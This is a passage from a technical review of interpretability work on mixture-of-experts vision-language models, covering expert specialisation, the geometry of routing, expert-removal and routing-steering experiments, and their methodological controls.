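Even if attention carried nothing between images and text, an inspector would still need to find out what each image expert computes. The best-known examples come from LIMoE. Besides the experts for animals, food and other subjects mentioned earlier, Mustafa and colleagues found some that specialise in simple features such as colours and lines, and others that specialise in faces or in writing that appears in pictures.

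These examples show that some image experts have recognisable preferences, but not how consistent those preferences are. Each expert in the smaller models receives thousands of patches, so the researchers show only the ones that the router assigned most confidently. An expert whose displayed patches show eyes may also process many patches without eyes.

The patterns for text are weaker. Even the clearest speciality in the largest model, nouns and adjectives, is a broad grammatical category. Only three or four experts per layer handle all the text, so they can hardly specialise narrowly. MoMa's four text experts may have the same problem.

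Better tests of such descriptions exist for language models. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, one language model labelled each expert based on the 20 text passages in which the expert's output was largest. Another model then judged which of 20 new passages fitted the label. The expert had been active in ten of them. Most experts scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines the share of correct passages the judge found with the share of its choices that were correct. Accepting every passage would score 0.67, so 0.8 is a clear improvement but far from perfect.

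Many of the labels are very specific. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Labels were more accurate in models where each token uses a smaller share of the experts, which suggests a disadvantage of small expert groups. In MoMa, an average image token uses one of four image experts, the same share as in Mixtral, the least sparse model in the study.

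A language model also used the labels to write 20 test sentences for each of 30 experts in OLMoE, and the researchers checked them by hand. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. But OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts on each token, so this mainly shows that the router selected the expert. Selecting eight experts at random would include it only 12.5 per cent of the time. The labels therefore help to predict when an expert runs, but are less informative about how much it then contributes.

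### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, are more sceptical. Because the router is only a matrix $W_r$, the difference in raw scores between any two vectors $x$ and $x'$ has a limit:

$$\lVert W_r x - W_r x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert W_r \rVert \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $\lVert W_r \rVert$ is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Similar vectors must get similar scores, so they usually go to the same experts. The paper proves a tighter version that depends mainly on the directions in which the vectors vary most, and confirms the pattern in five language models. On this view, image experts form because image vectors differ from text vectors, and the router needs no information about which expert is good at images.

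Understanding the experts would then be at least as hard as understanding the vectors, which is an unsolved problem. Wang and colleagues found that when different models answered the same question, the experts they used overlapped by about 60 per cent, no more than for entirely different questions. The experts that process a prompt also didn't predict which experts would be active when the model wrote its answer.

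These results show that a regular routing pattern needn't match a category people recognise. Experts could still have roles that people can describe, because vectors could be arranged by meaning.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether separate experts handle separate concepts. Both use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into a few features from a large learned set. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that more than half of about a million features in every layer each have a single dominant expert. *RouterInterp* (2026) took the 20 features that best predict when an expert runs, grouped them by meaning, and found them spread over many unrelated groups.

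Both results can be true. If a layer had 128 experts and each of its half a million features had one dominant expert, each expert would handle an average of about 4,100 features. It could then be clear which expert handles a given feature, even though each expert handles thousands of them.

Making experts much smaller doesn't fully solve the problem. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses experts so simple that each can change a token's vector in only one direction. Even so, only 15 per cent of them were clear specialists in one of ten categories, such as time, geography or finance.

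All of these detailed studies examined language models, where researchers can label an expert using the words it receives or promotes. Image experts will probably be harder to describe, because image patches have no such labels and someone has to look at each patch and decide whether the relevant feature is its colour, its texture or the object it belongs to.

### What a known boundary still offers

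Separating the attention weights as well, as in Mixture-of-Transformers, makes the transfer between modalities easier to locate. In one attention head of MoMa, image token $j$ contributes the following to text token $i$:

$$\alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The same two matrices also carry information from one text token to another. With separate attention weights, the contribution becomes

$$\alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V^{\text{image}} W_O^{\text{text}}$$

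This pair of matrices is used only when information passes from images to text, so an inspector could study it to learn which visual features the head can transfer. However, those features still arrive at a text token, and in the earlier example a text network would combine redness with the request for a colour.

Knowing which experts handle each modality also reduces the number to examine, even when the modalities share attention weights. An inspector looking for the experts that detect redness in image patches needs to examine only four of MoMa's eight experts in each layer. If a prompt contains only text, the inspector can ignore the image experts. Questions about how the model uses a picture in its answer still require examining both groups and the attention between them.

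### Do shared experts mark where images and text meet?

Learned routing might help with those questions. If a word that has taken in visual information goes to an expert that also processes image patches, the routing could show where the model combines text and images. Experts separate less by modality in the middle layers of Apple's model, which would fit this idea.

LIMoE shows why the inference is unsafe. In its small models, most experts process both image patches and words, but images and captions never exchange information before the final comparison, so these shared experts can't be where the model combines the two. The inequality above guarantees that similar vectors get similar scores, but very different vectors can get similar scores too, so two tokens that share an expert may have little in common.

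Text tokens could also contain visual information without the routing showing it. Chameleon's text vectors contain such information but remain almost at right angles to its image vectors, so a learned router in a model like this could keep sending text tokens to text experts. In LLaVA, by contrast, text and image vectors grow more similar in later layers, so shared experts might be more informative there.

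A direct test would give a model the same question after two different pictures and record whether the router sends the words to different experts. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in text. The word "apple" went to different experts in everyday language than in computer code, and the difference grew in later layers. If pictures had the same effect, changes in routing could help locate words that carry visual information. The test would also work under hard assignment with several text experts, because a learned router still chooses among them.

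## What removing or redirecting experts shows

Routing counts show which experts process image tokens, but not whether the model needs those experts. To find out, researchers have to remove experts, or change which ones run, and measure how performance changes. Such tests suggest that an expert can be dispensable even if it processes almost only image tokens.

### Busy experts are not always important

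*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tests whether routing statistics predict the effect of removing an expert in three language models. At each of 200 token positions per layer, the researchers ranked the active experts by a statistic, such as how often the router uses them. They then measured how prediction error changed when they removed the highest-ranked expert and when they removed the lowest-ranked one. If heavily used experts matter more, removing the highest-ranked one should increase the error more. None of the four statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more damage in any layer tested.

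Removing experts can do little harm partly because experts are redundant. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE that Engmann and colleagues tested, removing seven of a token's eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average, so almost any choice of experts to remove looks harmless there. In the last layer, removing two raised the loss by 0.155 nats. These experiments removed experts at one token position at a time, so they don't show what happens when an expert is missing from the whole input.

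### What a fair removal test needs

A test of whether a set of experts $S$ is functionally separate has to measure both modalities, and the text part should include prompts without pictures.

The test also needs a control, since removing a large number of experts of any kind may do damage. The investigator can remove $R$ random sets $C_1, \dots, C_R$ that are about as busy as $S$, and calculate the excess damage to modality $m$:

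$$\text{Excess}_m(S) = \Delta_m(S) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta_m(C_r)$$

$\Delta_m$ is the rise in error on modality $m$. If image experts are functionally separate, the excess is positive for images, and $\Delta$ is close to zero for text-only prompts.

Matching control sets by number of experts is easier, but it can mislead. The 727 vision-exclusive experts that *Lit Up but Not Needed* identified in Qwen3-VL are 11.8 per cent of all experts. They receive 24.8 per cent of the expert assignments for image tokens and 0.6 per cent of those for text tokens in the same prompts. A random set of 727 would receive about 11.8 per cent of each, so removing it would eliminate about half as many image-token assignments as removing the vision-exclusive experts, and about 20 times as many text-token assignments.

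The result also depends on how investigators remove an expert and at which tokens. They can reroute each of the expert's tokens to its next-best expert, which tests whether other experts can do the same work. Or they can keep the routing and set the removed expert's output to zero, which tests whether the model needs any such contribution. They can also remove the expert only at image tokens or only at text tokens, which *Lit Up but Not Needed* calls a scoped lesion. This shows whether the expert matters for processing the picture or for processing the question and answer.

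### LIMoE can encode text with four experts

Mustafa and colleagues removed experts from two small LIMoE models with 32 experts per layer. One model had a soft minimum of four text experts and the other of nine. For each layer, they ranked the experts by the fraction of text tokens each had processed near the end of training, then removed experts from the bottom of the ranking without further training. They did the same for images with a separate ranking.

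The experiments used two ways of masking the router. Router-drop removes an expert before the softmax, so the remaining probabilities increase to sum to 1. Router-pred calculates the softmax over all experts and then ignores the missing ones. In the earlier example, the word "dog" had probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.33 and 0.12 for four open experts. If only expert 4 remains, router-drop gives its output a weight of 1, while router-pred keeps the weight at 0.12.

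The two methods performed about equally well when few experts were missing, but router-pred was clearly better when many were. As the example shows, router-drop can give an expert far more influence than it had in training.

In the zero-shot ImageNet test, the model could encode the category names using only four of the 32 experts in each layer with little loss of accuracy. For images, however, nearly all experts handled patches, and accuracy fell as more experts were removed. Pruning could also remove the need for the 16-fold expert capacity used in this test, because the software would set capacities for four experts instead of 32.

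This is weak evidence of functional separation, because Mustafa and colleagues removed the experts that each modality used least. Most text tokens were already going to the few experts that remained, so the result largely confirms the routing counts. They did not test whether removing the text experts harms image encoding. It could, because if every expert carries an equal load, the four text experts in one model would also process about 5 per cent of all patches, and the nine in the other about 22 per cent. They also did not remove randomly chosen experts as a control.

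The result is even less informative about models in which text attends to images. LIMoE processes images and captions separately, so an expert that receives no text can't affect a caption's vector. In Qwen3-VL, such an expert could change image tokens that later text tokens attend to, so removing it based on text routing alone might damage the model's answers about images.

Average accuracy can also hide damage to rare cases. Mustafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which pruning hurt under-represented groups most, and suggest this is worth considering for their own pruning experiments.

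### Removing image experts from Qwen3-VL

*Lit Up but Not Needed* comes closer to a fair test. Removing all 727 vision-exclusive experts from Qwen3-VL lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average across the image tests. Removing random sets of the same size lowered accuracy more, but it also removed far more text processing.

A better comparison uses the 16 experts in each layer that receive the most image tokens. Of these 768 experts, 344 are vision-exclusive and 424 also process text. The two sets handle similar shares of the image assignments, 16.5 and 17.7 per cent. The paper removed each set by rerouting, and also silenced every routed expert at image tokens by setting its output to zero:

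| Experts removed from Qwen3-VL | Tokens affected | Average loss on eight image tests | Accuracy on TextVQA (reading text in photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 83.3% |
| 344 vision-exclusive | All | 0.7 points | 86.9% |
| 424 used by both modalities | All | 31.5 points | 15.6% |
| 424 used by both modalities | Image only | 1.0 points | 84.7% |
| 424 used by both modalities | Text only | 30.0 points | 21.4% |
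| Every routed expert | Image only | 3.6 points | 73.1% |

Removing the 424 mixed experts does much more harm than removing the vision-exclusive experts, but almost entirely at text tokens. Removing the mixed experts there also lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a text-only science test, by 22 points. Removing either set at image tokens has little effect. The vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL are therefore clearly separated by routing but not by function, since removing them has little effect on either modality.

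These experts do receive useful input. In a test about small objects, patches showing the relevant object were routed to them slightly more than background patches were, and the experts' outputs were of ordinary size. The paper concludes that other parts of the network can do the same work.

Load balancing may explain why Kimi-VL has so many vision-exclusive experts. The model adds a learned offset to each expert's routing score to spread the load. Removing the offsets reduced their number from 144 to 53 without changing the model's behaviour.

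The effect of silencing experts at image tokens varies by model. Silencing all routed experts there lowered the average score on five tests by 2 points in Kimi-VL and 25.5 in Gemma 4. Yet in both models, removing only the vision-exclusive experts did no more harm than removing random sets. Reading text in pictures depended on experts at image tokens in all three models, and TextVQA scores fell by 10 points in Qwen3-VL, 17 in Kimi-VL and 55 in Gemma 4.

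All three models also use a vision encoder, so image experts may be harder to replace in an early-fusion model such as MoMa. The five main tests are fairly small, with 120 questions each, so one answer changes a score by 0.8 points.

### Redirecting tokens to reasoning experts

In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) made some experts more likely to run, rather than removing them. They wanted to explain why models sometimes read a problem correctly from an image but fail to solve it. Qwen3-VL solved 92.8 per cent of 500 mathematics problems given as text, but 87.4 to 89.0 per cent when the same problems were rendered as images. A language model classified about 70 per cent of the additional errors as failures of reasoning rather than misreading.

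Xu and colleagues first checked whether the model represents numbers in pictures and text in compatible ways. They gave it a picture of a digit followed by the rest of a sum in text, such as a picture of "3" and then "+ 2 =". They then subtracted the text vector for that digit from the image tokens and added the vector for a different digit. In the middle layers, this changed the answer to match the new digit in over 90 per cent of tests. Incompatible representations therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for simple numbers.

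Their alternative, the routing distraction hypothesis, is that image input keeps the router from activating enough of the experts the reasoning task needs. They identified these domain experts by comparing how often each expert runs on text from the relevant domain and on general text. An expert qualifies if the difference exceeds 30 percentage points, and 20 examples from the domain are enough to find the domain experts. In Qwen3-VL, the mathematics experts were mostly in the middle layers, while the experts activated more often for images were in the early and last layers.

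The main intervention raises the raw routing score $r_k$ of each domain expert in proportion to the standard deviation $s$ of all scores in the layer:

$$r'_k = r_k + \lambda s$$

In the earlier example, the raw scores for "dog" were 1.2, 0.2, 1.0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.51. If expert 3 were a domain expert and $\lambda = 0.5$, its score would rise from 1.0 to 1.25 and it would replace expert 1 as the first choice. If the gap between their original scores were large enough, expert 1 would stay first. A "hard" version raises every domain expert to the top score, however large the gap. The control raises the same number of randomly chosen experts by $\lambda s$.

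Xu and colleagues tested three models on six benchmarks. Three consisted of mathematics, chemistry and physics problems rendered as images, and the other three of mathematics problems with diagrams or scenes. The table gives average accuracy:

| Model | Unchanged | Random experts | Domain experts, hard | Domain experts, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 28.7% | 27.8% | 29.4% | **31.0%** |
| Qwen3-VL | 59.2% | 56.3% | 56.4% | **60.7%** |
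| Llama 4 Scout | 47.9% | 47.1% | 44.7% | **49.1%** |

The soft version raised accuracy in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 3.17 percentage points, for Kimi-VL on MathVerse, a benchmark of geometry and function graphs. Some gains amount to very few questions. Qwen3-VL's 1.16-point gain in physics is one question out of 86. The settings were also the best of those compared on these benchmarks, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

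The random control matches the number of experts but not how likely the router was to select them. Domain experts often have high router scores already, so raising those scores may disturb the routing less than raising the scores of rarely selected experts. A control with equally active experts would test this.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of domain matters. When Xu and colleagues identified the experts using simple arithmetic instead of MathVerse's own text, Qwen3-VL's gain on MathVerse shrank from 1.91 to 0.25 points, and Llama 4 did worse than it had without intervention. Kimi-VL still gained 1.90 points.

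These results suggest that experts identified using only text can help solve problems posed as pictures. But the intervention also applies while the model writes its answer, so the benefit may arise at text tokens, where *Lit Up but Not Needed* found the greatest dependence on experts. Xu and colleagues don't report how the intervention affects text-only problems, and they acknowledge that they would need more controlled tests to establish strict causality.

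### Retraining experts by subject

*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* tests whether retraining only the relevant experts is enough to adapt a model to a subject. Its ExpertLens method selects these experts using the router weights and needs no examples from the subject. ExpertLens selected 2,768 of Qwen3-VL's 6,144 experts for mathematics, 1,103 for medicine and 1,290 for remote sensing, with little overlap.

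The researchers trained the model on the three subjects in turn, using 4,000 examples for each. They updated the selected experts, the router, the attention projections and the output layer, and froze the other experts and the vision encoder. This changed 21.7 to 47.0 per cent of the parameters and was on average four times as fast as training everything. They also tried LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. Accuracy after each subject's training was:

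| What training updates | Mathematics | Medicine | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 63.8% | 53.6% | 51.6% |
| ExpertLens selection | **64.6%** | **53.7%** | **51.9%** |
| As many randomly chosen experts | 60.8% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| LoRA | 55.8% | 52.0% | 49.4% |

A second control chose random experts only from those that ExpertLens had not selected. It did worse than ExpertLens in medicine and remote sensing but matched it in mathematics. The mathematics result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the experts ExpertLens selected for mathematics are special. The ordinary random sets did worse in mathematics than this second control, even though they should include about 45 per cent of those experts and the second control included none.

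Much of the adaptation also happened outside the experts. Training only the selected experts gave 52.2 per cent in mathematics. Training the router as well raised this to 63.4 per cent, and including the attention projections and output layer raised it to 66.1 per cent. The experiment supports choosing experts by subject as an efficient way to train, but it doesn't test separation by modality, because it removes no experts and all its benchmarks involve images.

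### Whole expert groups under hard assignment

A limited literature search found no study that removes all the image experts or all the text experts from a trained hard-assigned model and measures the effect on both modalities. *Long-Tailed Distribution-Aware Router For Mixture-of-Experts in Large Vision-Language Model* (2025) compares versions of the model MoE-LLaVA with separate vision and language experts, but these versions are different designs, not one model with experts removed.

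Some effects of removing experts can be predicted from the routing rule without an experiment. MoMa sends text tokens only to text experts, so an engineer who needs it only for text can delete its image experts without changing the output, as long as the model generates no image codes. Such a deletion can remove a large share of a model's parameters. In BEiT-3, for example, vision experts hold more than a third of them.

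An engineer can also freeze the text experts and train the image experts on new pictures. Text-only behaviour stays the same only if everything else that text uses is frozen too, including the shared attention weights. The adaptation study suggests that this restriction could limit performance, since training experts alone worked much less well. MoMa's separate image router could still be trained without affecting text-only prompts. Mixture-of-Transformers would allow more training, because its image attention weights don't affect those prompts either.

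All of this would hold even if the image experts' weights were random, so it doesn't prove functional separation. It remains unknown how much image processing depends on the image experts and whether the text experts could do the same work.

Lin and colleagues' MoMa would be suitable for testing both removal and redirection. An investigator could remove its four image experts in one run and, as a control, two image and two text experts in another. If the data contained equal numbers of image and text tokens, both removals would affect the same number of expert assignments. A third run could send image tokens through the text experts. If image prediction hardly got worse, the two groups would be largely interchangeable in function despite their separate routing. The MoIIE study found similar scores for image and text experts, which gives some reason to expect this result in models whose experts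 all start as copies of one network.
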